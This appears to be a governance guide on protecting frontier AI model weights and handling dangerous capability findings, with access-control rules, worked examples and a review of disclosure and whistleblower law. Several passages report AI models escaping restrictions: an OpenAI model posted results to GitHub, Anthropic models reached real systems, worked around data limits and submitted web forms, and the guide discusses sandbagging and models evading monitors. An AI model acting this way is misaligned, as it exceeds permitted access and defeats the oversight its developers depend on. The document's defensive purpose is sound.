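Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is easily confused with RAND's SL3, but the two differ on insiders. Anthropic described its ASL-3 controls in May 2025 as protection against non-state attackers, and the standard excludes sophisticated insiders, whereas SL3 covers insider threats. Google DeepMind recommends RAND's levels in its framework, but this does not mean it has reached them.

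### Listing the copies and assigning owners

The procedure begins with an inventory of every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, fine-tuned versions, backups and copies held by cloud companies or outside evaluators. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes finding an extra copy with weaker protection, so an attacker can get around strong controls elsewhere by stealing a copy that nobody has listed.

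The company should have staff compile the inventory by hand and also use software to search its storage for weight files. Staff know why each copy exists, but they forget some copies that a search would find. The company should investigate any mismatch between the two. If searches keep finding unlisted files, people are making copies outside the procedure. If searches never find any, somebody should plant a test file to check that the search works.

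The main choice about copies outside the company is whether to send weights at all. An evaluator with its own copy can study the model more deeply, but the developer then depends on the evaluator's security. OpenAI told VentureBeat that it gives third parties access to its most capable models through an application programming interface (API), which lets them use a model without receiving its weights. API access should be enough for most outside tests.

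The inventory should also list every way people can use an unreleased model. For 11 months, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons questions were off on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. The company's first Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

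Each copy then needs an owner, either a person or a team. A team can respond when somebody is on holiday, but each member may assume that a colleague is checking the copy. Naming one person and a deputy covers absences and makes clear who is responsible. The research manager is best placed to justify keeping a copy, but the security team should be able to delete it if the justification fails. One sign that it has failed is that the owner has left the company or cannot explain why the copy still exists.

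### Defining roles and approving access

Many companies grant access by job title, which is easy to administer but gives every researcher the same permissions. Granting it by task takes more work and leaves far fewer people with access they do not need. The procedure should separate these permissions:

- sending questions to the model;
- running an approved job that loads the weights without displaying them;
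- reading the weight files directly;
- copying or moving the files;
- changing who has any of these permissions.

Most staff need only the first two. Nobody who can change the permissions should also be able to read the files, because that person could grant access and use it without a second person. Senior managers should not have an automatic exemption. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends that the industry protect weights against insiders, including the chief executive. If many people hold a permission they have not used for months, the company has defined its roles too broadly.

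The company can give employees permanent permission to access the files directly or make them ask each time. Permanent permission is faster, but anyone who steals an employee's credentials can use it at any time. Temporary access limits that danger and creates a record of why the employee needed the files. But it has to be quick to obtain, or staff will find ways around the request process.

The number of approvers also matters. A single approver can act quickly but may be a friend of the requester, or may be the person trying to steal the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 controls include a system that requires two people to authorise certain actions. An approver who knows the research and one who works in security will notice different problems. Approvals that take a few seconds, or pairs of colleagues who always approve each other's requests, suggest that approvers aren't reading the requests.

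### Limiting exports and keeping logs

Because weight files are large, a company can slow down a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the storage area. If a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes an hour, sending the whole file out would take 200 hours, more than eight days, which gives the security team time to intervene. Anthropic's controls include limits of this kind. The limit should apply to the total data leaving over a period, not just to each transfer.

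A company can block unusual transfers or only raise an alarm. Blocking is safer but can interrupt a legitimate move to a new data centre, so the procedure needs a way to approve large transfers in advance. The control is failing if temporary exceptions stay in force after the transfer is finished or if a test transfer sets off no alarm.

The log should record who or what opened a file, when, from which machine and under which approval. It should include every read as well as every copy, even though this produces a lot of data, because an investigator who suspects theft will need to know who had the file open. The people whose actions the log records must not be able to alter it.

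Someone also has to act on the log. Software can compare each event with the person's normal work and alert the security team to anything unusual. NIST's catalogue includes this kind of monitoring, but the list in myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* marks it only for high-impact systems, so a weight procedure should require it explicitly. The clearest signs of failure are a read with no matching approval and an alarm that nobody investigated.

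### Renewing and removing access

Recertification means checking at intervals that everyone with access still needs it. The company can remove access unless a manager renews it, or keep it unless a manager objects. Removing access by default is much safer because managers often ignore routine requests. But it could stop a long training run if the account behind the run expires overnight, so each account used by software needs a person who is responsible for renewing it and is warned before it expires. If reviews never remove anyone's access, the reviewers are probably not checking who still needs it.

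When a company dismisses an employee, it should remove the person's access to weights before or during the dismissal meeting. Resignations are harder, because someone working a month's notice may have useful work to finish. Usually the company can end that person's direct access to the weights but let them keep email and ordinary tools. It should do the same when somebody moves to another team.

Former employees may still be able to reach the weights after the company closes their accounts if they created keys or automated programs that have access. The company can check for this by comparing its list of former staff with the owners of all active accounts, keys and programs. Any match shows that the process for removing access has failed.

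### Emergencies and suspected theft

If the procedure has no emergency route, people are likely to improvise one. An emergency account can give an engineer access immediately, alert the security team and expire after a few hours, with a review the next working day. Alternatively, the company can keep approvers on call at all times, which costs more but preserves the two-person check. A company should use the emergency account only when waiting for the approvers would cause serious damage.

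In the earlier example, the engineer who copied a checkpoint because the approved machines were full did not face an emergency. She needed spare approved machines and somebody to call on a Friday evening. If staff use emergency access every week, the company probably has a similar shortage that it should fix.

For suspected theft, the hardest choice is who may cut off access. An on-call security officer should have the authority to suspend access alone, because nobody can recall a stolen copy and the officer can act within minutes, when a senior executive may be asleep. This may sometimes stop work over a false alarm. Executives can weigh the effects of stopping research, so they should decide when to restore access.

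The written response should tell the officer to:

1. suspend the suspected accounts and block transfers out of the storage area;
2. preserve the logs and the affected machines;
3. replace any keys the thief might have used;
4. identify exactly which model is missing and find out what tests have revealed about it;
5. notify the managers and authorities on a prepared list.

A drill will show whether the procedure works. The most useful measurement is the time between the first alarm and the suspension of access. If the officer spends that time finding out who has authority, the procedure has failed, even if every document is in order.

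### Use without theft: the Mythos Preview reports

In April 2026, a small group began using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission on the day the company announced the model's restricted release. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they communicated on a private Discord channel and guessed the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

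In August, Anthropic described an April incident in which contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an API key through a security flaw. The key let them run models that their tasks did not require. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for two of those weeks. Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outsider. Anthropic's and Clubic's accounts may describe the same event, but their details differ and neither confirms that they do.

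None of these reports describes anyone copying the weights. The people involved could use the model only through Anthropic's systems, so Anthropic could end their use by closing the route they took. It could not do this to someone who had stolen the weights.

Unauthorised use is still serious, because a model with strong hacking skills can do damage within days, and RAND's list of attacks on weights includes using a model's answers to build an imitation. Controls on weight storage would not have detected either kind of access described here, because neither required opening the files. A procedure therefore needs separate rules for reading weights and for using unreleased models, and developers should not report every case of unauthorised use as theft.

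Contractors are a weak point in both sets of rules. Clubic reports that about 50,000 people worked on Anthropic's feedback platforms and that many of the companies that hired them could not screen out even an unsophisticated malicious applicant. A developer could require better checks from its vendors, but it would then depend on their diligence. It could instead vet everyone itself, which would be very expensive for work that may last a few weeks.

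Giving contractors less access is a more reliable solution. They rarely need weights, and many can do their work with released models. Those who must use an unreleased model should have individual accounts that work only for the assigned task and expire when it ends. Full vetting then makes sense for the few contractors who maintain weight storage. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving developers more access to government vetting programmes, which would be most useful for this small group.

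### Researchers who need the files

Researchers who study what happens inside a model need more than the answers an ordinary interface gives, but even they do not always need to copy the weights. They can send their analysis program to a secure machine, run it there and take away only the results. RAND calls systems that permit this "copy-resistant interfaces".

The company must then decide how closely to inspect the programs and results. Reviewing each program catches more problems but delays experiments. A limit on the size of results works automatically but may block useful data. A reasonable compromise is to apply the limit to everyone and have a person review requests to exceed it. Researchers can develop their methods on published or older models and use the secure machine only for the final experiments. If they keep asking for exceptions, the interface probably lacks something they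 need.

### AI agents with credentials

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line. If it works through an engineer's account, it has all of the engineer's permissions, and its actions appear in the log as the engineer's. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, with an expiry time tied to the task and fewer permissions than the person who started the agent.

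An agent should not count as one of the two people who approve access, because an engineer who controls an agent could otherwise supply both approvals. Agents can still start training jobs if a separate system loads the weights and never lets the agents read them. Approving each action an agent takes would remove most of the benefit of using agents, so it makes more sense for the company to approve the whole task and block certain actions completely, including copying weights.

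US government guidance supports much of this. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for testing and training advanced agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend limiting agents to the access a task requires and giving particular attention to ways of copying weights or running a model without monitoring. They also recommend planting decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, and checking monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms before restarting agents after an incident.

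The guidance focuses on actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. It treats an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions as a different kind of case, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. A weight-access procedure should cover both cases, since the company loses the same file either way.

Developers have reason to expect configuration mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an error in an outside evaluator's test environment let them reach the internet. A test environment should have no connection to weight storage, so that a similar error cannot expose the weights.

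Many organisations could not see an AI agent doing something wrong. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access in the age* cites a US defence agency's bulletin in which 44% of surveyed organisations had little or no view of what their agents were doing. The figure is not specific to leading AI developers, but any of them could check its own view by asking its security team to list every active agent and each agent's credentials.

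### Weights that the developer will publish

A company that intends to publish a model's weights should still protect them until release, because it may change its mind if final tests reveal a dangerous ability. If the weights had already leaked, the company could no longer withhold them.

A plan to publish is also weak evidence that a model is safe. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of models with published weights. Only one met all four evaluation practices the paper recommends, and most met none. The procedure should therefore apply in full until the company has finished its tests and an authorised person has approved publication. Relaxing it in the last few days before publication would save little work.

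After a developer publishes a model's weights, users need to know that the file they download is genuine. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures for this, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The developer must protect the signing key and the original file from tampering. Unpublished versions of the same model, such as one without safety training, should remain under the full procedure.

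### An invented example: from 600 readers to 25

The company in this example and all its figures are invented. It has 2,000 staff, and an inventory finds that 600 of them can read the storage area for unreleased weights. The company asks what each person actually needs:

| People | What they use the weights for | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | Asking the model questions and running tests | An interface that returns answers and never weights |
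| 150 | Training and modifying models | Approved jobs in which a software account loads the weights |
| 45 | Nothing; the permissions date from old projects | No access |
| 25 | Repairing storage or studying the files directly | Temporary access on request |

The main part of the written rule reads:

1. No person or AI agent may read, copy or move the weights of an unreleased model without a current approval. Approved jobs may load weights only through the designated software account.
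2. Only the 25 people on the access list may request approval. The head of security reviews the list every three months, and a person's place on it lapses unless the head of security renews it.
3. A request must name the copy, the task, the machine and the finishing time. Two other people must approve it, including one from the security team. Approval lasts no longer than eight hours.
4. Weights must stay on approved machines. Moving them elsewhere requires a separate approval under the same conditions.
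5. The storage system must log every read and transfer. Nobody on the access list may alter the log.
6. An on-call security officer may suspend any access immediately.

Suppose each of the 25 makes two requests a week. If a request takes 15 minutes to write and each approver spends 10 minutes on it, the 50 requests take about 29 hours of staff time a week. Suppose also that one in ten of the 530 people who now use the interface or the job system runs into a limitation each week and loses two hours. That adds 106 hours a week.

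The total is about 135 hours a week, or 0.17% of the company's 80,000 working hours. If each of those 53 people lost an eight-hour day instead, the total would rise to about 453 hours, or 0.57%. Moving everyone to the new systems might also take six hours per person, a one-time total of 3,180 hours. These figures leave out the cost of building the interface and paying people to be on call.

The average also doesn't show which staff the delays affect most. A researcher whose experiment stops at midnight may lose the whole night, while most staff notice no difference. The company should measure delays by team and add approvers or improve the interface where delays are longest. Otherwise the teams with the most urgent work will have the strongest reason to break the rule.

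The benefit is harder to calculate. If each person who can read the weights independently had a 1-in-10,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would fall from about 6% to 0.25%. The two approvals should stop some of the remaining attempts. But the improvement could be smaller, because anyone trying to bribe or threaten an employee now has a strong reason to target those 25 people.

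Someone could still take a copy of the weights in other ways. Three people could work together, or one person could give the approvers a convincing false reason. The administrators of the storage and approval systems may be able to change the permissions, and the software account that loads weights for 150 people could have a flaw. The cloud company's staff may have physical access to the machines. A capable state could attack any of these. The 380 people who use the interface could also misuse the model without taking a copy.

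The rule should make the company count everyone who can reach the weights, including administrators who could add themselves to the access list or bypass it. If 25 people are on the list and 15 other administrators could do this, 40 people can reach the weights, and the company should be careful about telling its board that only 25 can.

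## Writing the procedure for capability findings

A procedure for capability findings has to tell staff when to report a finding as well as when to keep it confidential. How strict it should be depends on the harm a finding could do. An attacker might learn from it, an employee might profit from it, or the people who should act on it might never hear of it. A rule that guards against one harm can make another more likely. For example, restricting a test result to five people will probably prevent a leak, but it also makes it easy for those five to conceal the result.

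### Findings that help an attacker

The most dangerous part of a finding is usually the method, such as the questions that led the model to give expert help with a virus or the trick that got past its safeguards. A company should store the method separately from the conclusion, so that an executive can read the conclusion without seeing the method.

Findings can also leak without an attacker. In March 2026, Nolan reported that Anthropic had left details of an unreleased model in an unsecured data store (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). Close to 3,000 files were public, including a draft blog post about a model that posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). The draft named the model Claude Mythos, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model it considered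 "a step change" (Fortune, 2026).

*Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the leaked draft had two versions, identical except for the model's name. In the draft, Anthropic claimed "dramatically higher scores on tests" than any earlier model. The company described the documents as early drafts of content it was considering for publication, which leaves little doubt that the leak was genuine. A few days later, it also accidentally released the source code of its coding tool.

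A publicity draft like this one probably helps competitors and speculators more than attackers, because it doesn't need to include test methods. But it shows how a result can leave the testing team in a document the team didn't write. The restriction should apply to the information, not just to the original file. Anyone who quotes a restricted result in a slide or a press release should have to restrict the new document in the same way, and drafts should stay private unless someone deliberately publishes them.

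OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a leak caused by a model rather than an employee. OpenAI had an unreleased model work on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site. The unreleased model followed the benchmark's instructions and got around restrictions that should have kept it off the internet.

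OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the model's technique, including one by a model from Anthropic, a competitor. The technique was fairly harmless, but a method for getting weapons advice would have spread just as fast. A company can't rely on telling a model to keep a result private or on deleting it afterwards. It should prevent any system that holds restricted findings from sending data outside.

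### Findings used for private gain

According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee over prediction-market trades. Fidji Simo, then a senior executive at OpenAI, had told staff about the dismissal earlier that year. OpenAI confirmed that its policies prohibit using confidential information for such trades but did not name the employee or describe the trades.

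The dismissal is well established, but the wider pattern of insider betting is only a suspicion. The analytics firm Unusual Whales flagged the 77 positions using signs such as account age, trading history and bet size. Two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, one new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never bet again.

An insider, a journalist, an investor or somebody who guessed well could have placed that bet. An analyst who searches many accounts for well-timed winners will also find some that were lucky. No public evidence connects the dismissed employee to any of the flagged accounts. A company can open an investigation based on such an analysis, but should not discipline anyone on that basis alone.

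OpenAI had an explicit rule to enforce because it had recently changed its policy to ban these bets clearly, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other organisations and found that few had explicit rules about such bets. A general ban on using one's position for personal gain might cover them, but an employee could more plausibly claim not to have known they were banned.

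Companies can't count on the betting platforms to stop insiders. Polymarket's chief executive once praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Kalshi, a stricter competitor, opened more than 200 insider-trading investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

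The people who guard information may also be tempted to use it. In May 2026 US authorities charged a Google security engineer, alleging that he made more than $1 million from bets based on inside information about what people were searching for, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). In September he asked the court to dismiss the charge, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

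Engineers need unpublished benchmark scores to improve the model, so restricting how they use the scores is a better way to prevent betting than hiding them. The rule should prohibit staff and contractors from betting or trading on a score and from passing it to anyone who might, much as securities law does for inside information. It should cover shares in suppliers and competitors as well as prediction markets. Both prohibitions can end when the company publishes the score. The company should keep a list of everyone who knew the score before then, so that it can investigate suspicious bets.

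### Findings that nobody acts on

A company can fail to act on a finding without anyone deciding to hide it. A tester may think the result is a fluke, and her manager may want a second run before telling the executives. If the launch is only days away, the second run may not finish before it.

OpenAI handled the GitHub posting much better internally than publicly. It paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and added monitoring before it restored limited access. But it did not tell the public until at least ten weeks after the posting, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Two months before that disclosure, OpenAI had celebrated the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour. Transformer adds that no law required OpenAI to take the model out of use.

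A rule against this harm has to name who must receive a finding and by when, without punishing people for investigating. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to disclose internal practices could discourage companies from examining them too closely. A company should therefore judge its testers by whether they ran the tests and recorded the results, never by how reassuring the results were.

### Recording and classifying a finding

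The person who sees the result should record it the same day. The entry should include the exact model version, the test, the raw results and the tester's interpretation. It should also describe what the team did to check for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs badly to hide an ability. Anthropic included such checks in a 24-hour review before it put Claude Mythos Preview into internal use (Delaney et al.).

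To reveal tampering, the software can compute a hash for each entry. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the text. Each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, so a person who changes an old result would have to recompute every later hash to hide the change. An administrator could still do that, so the company should send the latest hash to an outside party every day. Staff can correct mistakes by adding a new entry and leaving the original in place.

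Everyone should be able to add to the log, so that a junior tester can record a finding without her team leader's agreement. Only a few people should be able to read the whole log, because it would list the company's most dangerous results.

The tester then gives the finding a provisional class, based on the worst reading that the evidence reasonably supports. A classification officer from outside the product team confirms or changes the class within a day. A company might use four classes:

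| Class | Example | Who may read it | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A test that crashed because of a software bug | The project team | Nobody else |
| Market-sensitive | An unpublished benchmark score | Listed staff who need it for their work | The legal team, the same week |
| Warning | A model tried to use a system it had no permission for | The safety and security teams and the engineers involved | The safety officer and head of security, within 24 hours |
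| Hazardous | A test suggesting serious help with a weapon | Named individuals, with separate permission for the method | The safety officer and head of security at once, and the board within 24 hours |

Some findings fit two classes. A record hacking score, for example, is both market-sensitive and hazardous. In that case the company should apply the tighter limit on readers and the earlier deadline, and also ban betting.

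If testers classify too little as hazardous, too many people will see dangerous results. If they classify almost everything as hazardous, engineers lose results they need, and executives stop reading the alerts. The classification officer can watch for overclassification by checking each quarter how many findings were later moved to a lower class.

### Deciding who may read it

Each person's access should depend on what they have to decide. The head of security and the engineers who design a model's test environments need to know that the model can break into networks, but they don't need the exact instructions the testers used. A specialist checking whether the test was sound does need those instructions.

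Wide access makes leaks and bets more likely, and the people responsible harder to identify. If access is too narrow, the company may exclude the only biologist who could have recognised an error in the test, or leave the result entirely with managers whose bonuses depend on the launch. At least one reader of every hazardous finding should therefore work outside the team that built the model. Anyone who asks to read a finding should get an answer within a day, with reasons if the answer is no.

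AI assistants can undermine these limits if they search company documents for any employee who asks. The company should exclude restricted findings from what these assistants can search. It should also keep each finding from the model it describes, because a misbehaving model could use the finding to evade its monitors.

### Escalating and deciding

Deadlines should run from when the tester records the result, because confirming it may take weeks. OpenAI has acted on an unconfirmed finding. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, "preliminary evidence" of critical hacking abilities in Astra added urgency to the company's work on monitoring and containing models at every stage of training.

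A hazardous finding should go to two people who report to different executives. A single manager could delay it by doing nothing, and the leadership would soon ignore the messages if all of them received every odd result. The software should prompt each recipient to acknowledge the alert and contact a deputy if that recipient doesn't reply within an hour.

The safety officer should be able to restrict the model immediately, without anyone's approval. The chief executive can later lift the restriction, but must give written reasons. The restriction can be partial. For example, the company might keep using a version with safeguards for writing code and withdraw the version without them.

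Before OpenAI restored access to the model that had posted on GitHub, it recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is a sensible way to test a fix, but it mostly covers known failures, and OpenAI graded its own results. The written decision to restore access should therefore specify what evidence would reverse it and include any objections.

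One person should make each decision after reading the written arguments of a few others. If twenty people share the decision, no one is clearly responsible for it, and if the executive in charge of the launch decides alone, nobody may challenge the commercial case.

### Telling people outside the company

Two papers from 2026 offer detailed advice on what developers should tell outsiders about models in internal use. Delaney and colleagues want a report to make a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the company can use the model acceptably safely. The argument covers two dangers, a model that misbehaves and an insider who misuses it, and it examines each for means, motive and opportunity:

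- **Means** covers what the model or person is able to do. Evidence includes scores on hacking tests and trials of whether the model helps people more than public models do.
- **Motive** covers whether the model or person is inclined to cause harm. For a model, the evidence includes how it behaves when it seems to be unobserved. For staff, it includes background checks and records of security violations.
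- **Opportunity** covers whether the controls would stop or detect the attempt. Evidence includes the number of people with each kind of access and the results of staged attacks.

A new capability finding mostly affects the argument about means. Delaney and colleagues expect safety cases that rest on what a model cannot do to weaken soonest, because models keep improving. They also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its conclusion and to explain any evidence it leaves out. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether the company skipped a test for a good reason or forgot it.

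Charnock and colleagues organise their proposal as questions about what a model can do, how the company uses it, which safeguards apply and how the company governs it. They consider four questions most urgent:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company look for, and how will it respond to them?
2. How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of the company's public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal model?
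4. What share of changes to the system that trains new models does a human expert review, and how?

Answering the second question requires a company to pass on the substance of its capability findings. Charnock and colleagues accept that an answer could alert competitors to a new model, and suggest telling regulators and auditors first and the public a little later.

The papers largely agree about timing. Delaney and colleagues recommend an update within 14 days if new evidence undermines any part of the safety case, and a report every three months in case many small changes have added up. Charnock and colleagues propose a report after any significant change in how the company uses its internal models, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also propose that companies report new uses on sensitive tasks, even if the existing safety case covers them.

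Delaney and colleagues' trigger suits capability findings better because it depends on new evidence about risk. But it lets the company decide whether that evidence undermines the company's own argument. A fixed rule would help, such as treating every hazardous finding as undermining it. Fourteen days is also too long to wait before telling a government that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, so the company should send a short warning first and the full update later.

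Besides the public summary and the fuller report for regulators, Delaney and colleagues want a technical annex with the exact instructions and scoring methods, so that others can repeat the tests. For a biological test, that annex might be the most dangerous document the company owns. It should go only to evaluators who can store it securely and have the expertise to use it.

More detail in a report helps only if someone has time to study it. According to Transformer, a single science adviser in California reviews the confidential summaries that developers file with the state. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that a report is useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess it. A developer that wants its warning understood should start the report with what has changed since the previous one.

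A company can also give different recipients different amounts of information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its models exploited a basic software flaw, worked around data access limits, or submitted a form on a real website when they should not have. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. In public, it described the kinds of behaviour but withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

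That is a good way to divide the information, because the agencies needed to know which site was at risk and the public did not. The drawback is that outsiders have to accept Anthropic's judgement that the incidents had minimal impact.

### Keeping the record

The company should keep each finding for as long as anyone might use the model, and for several years afterwards. If a model leaks, investigators may need to know what it could do, even if its developer stopped using it long ago.

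The method needs different treatment because, once a safeguard has fixed a weakness and nobody needs the details, keeping them in the main log only gives a thief more to find. The company can move them to encrypted storage that two people must open together. The record would be useless if the company lost the keys or if only a departed employee understood the entry, so someone should open a few old entries each year to check that staff can still read and understand them.

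### Confidentiality and the right to report

Suppose a company's policy forbids staff to share test results outside the company without a manager's approval. A researcher who believes her manager is ignoring a dangerous result would have to ask that manager for permission to report it. The law may override the policy, but she would have to figure that out alone, with her job at risk. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, colleagues with similar worries may well have decided to say nothing, whether or not the dismissals were fair.

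California's SB 53 deals with part of this problem. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a danger, or retaliate against them for doing so. The protection has four main limits:

- **Who:** employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- **What:** information that gives them reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk.
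- **To whom:** the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem.
- **How:** large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and tell directors and officers about reports every quarter.

If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees considerably, since they rarely have documents that reveal a manager's motive.

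But many people who learn of a dangerous finding fall outside the definition of a covered employee. A software engineer who comes across a buried test result may not be responsible for assessing risk, and a contractor is not an employee. The list of recipients does not include journalists or independent safety organisations. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but a company can often ignore a frightening result without breaking any law.

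Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect more people, covering independent contractors as well as employees throughout the country. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to reach California's threshold for catastrophic risk.

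Under the bill, people could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or somebody with authority inside the company. Like SB 53, the bill does not list the press or outside researchers as recipients. It would protect reports about poor security for model weights as well as capability findings. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and later go to court, to seek reinstatement and double back pay. An employment contract could not waive these rights.

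A company can write stronger protection into its own procedure, and a legislature can require it to. A short clause might read:

1. Nobody may share a restricted finding with a person who lacks permission to read it, or use the finding to trade or bet.
2. Nothing in this procedure or in any contract prevents a person from reporting a finding to the board, a government authority or a member of a legislature, or from asking a lawyer for advice about doing so. The person does not need permission and does not have to tell the company.
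3. A person making a report should describe the danger but leave out instructions for causing harm, unless the authority asks for them and provides a secure way to send them.
4. The company may not punish anyone for a report made in good faith, even if the finding later proves mistaken.

The second point protects contractors because it applies to every "person". It mentions lawyers because a confidentiality rule might otherwise prevent someone from getting legal advice. The third point limits the damage if a report leaks, but it uses "should" so that a company can't dismiss someone for including slightly too much detail.

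The hardest choice is whether to add outside safety organisations. They may understand a result better than a government office would, but many can't keep it secure. The company could check the security of a few organisations, name them in advance, and let staff share conclusions with them without asking permission.

### A possible biological weapon: the first 72 hours

In this invented example, a company asks 40 volunteers without specialist training to each write a plan for a difficult piece of laboratory work related to biological weapons. Twenty use an unreleased model without safeguards, and twenty use the company's public model. Nobody carries out the work. The company's biosecurity lead judges nine of the plans from the first group workable, but only two from the second.

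If the models were equally helpful, a gap at least this large in the new model's favour would appear by chance about 1.5% of the time. The result is worrying but far from conclusive. The tester records it at 10:00 on a Friday, and the weekend counts towards the deadlines.

| Hour | Role | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tester | Records the result and classifies it as hazardous; the software alerts the safety officer and head of security |
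| 1 | Safety officer | Suspends all use of the version without safeguards |
| 4 | Head of security | Checks every copy of that version and blocks transfers |
| 12 | Biosecurity lead | Reports a flaw: she knew which model each volunteer had used. Sends the plans, without labels, to two outside biologists |
| 24 | Safety officer | Sends the chief executive and the chair of the board's safety committee one page on what the company knows and does not know |
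| 36 | Government liaison | Gives a confidential warning to the government body that tests the company's models, marked as preliminary |
| 48 | Outside biologists | Return their scores |
| 60 | Product lead and safety officer | Write separate recommendations; the tester adds her comments |
| 72 | Chief executive | Decides, and records the reasons |

The outside biologists find eight workable plans from the new model and three from the public one. A gap of at least that size would appear by chance about 8% of the time. The product lead argues that the finding no longer holds and that the launch should go ahead. The safety officer replies that the new model still did better, and that a trial with 40 people could easily miss a real difference.

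The chief executive allows staff to keep using the version with safeguards for programming. Twelve named testers regain access to the version without safeguards, and the company postpones the release until it has run a trial with 60 people in each group. If the new proportions held, one group would produce 24 workable plans and the other nine, a gap that would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. The government liaison sends the new scores to the testing body, because leaving a warning uncorrected would make the company's next one less credible.

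Apart from the volunteers, who saw only their own plans, ten people connected with the company know the conclusion, and four of them have seen the plans. If the safety officer had told all the researchers why the model was unavailable, somebody might have repeated the experiment out of curiosity. If only the tester and the biosecurity lead had known the result, nobody would have checked the security of the weights, and the lead might not have admitted the flaw in her own scoring.

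If the chief executive misses the deadline, the restrictions stay in force and the software alerts the chair of the safety committee. The tester receives the decision and the reasons for it. If she thinks it is reckless, she can report it to the board or the government under the clause above without asking anyone's permission. If the larger trial shows no difference between the models, the classification officer moves the finding to a lower class by adding a new entry, and Friday's result stays in the log.

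## Reviewing whether the procedures are adequate and followed

A reviewer can check whether a company followed its procedure (compliance) or whether the procedure is good enough (adequacy). Checking compliance means comparing records with a written rule, and someone with little knowledge of AI can do much of it. To judge adequacy, the reviewer has to work out what a thief, a careless employee or a misbehaving model could do even if everyone obeyed the rule.

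### Passing on compliance and failing on adequacy

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents shows that a procedure can be widely followed and still be inadequate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported leaving less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored. But its monitors missed the Hugging Face breach because the ones that read a model's reasoning did not run on the hacking tests from which the models escaped.

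If a written procedure had required OpenAI to monitor 99% of agent traffic, a reviewer checking only compliance would have compared the reported figure with the rule and passed the company. One checking adequacy would have asked what activity the figure excluded and which monitors covered the most dangerous work. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

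A procedure for weights can also be followed exactly and still be inadequate. The log might show two approvals for every copy, both from people who report to the manager who requested it. The records would be complete, but that manager could still take the model.

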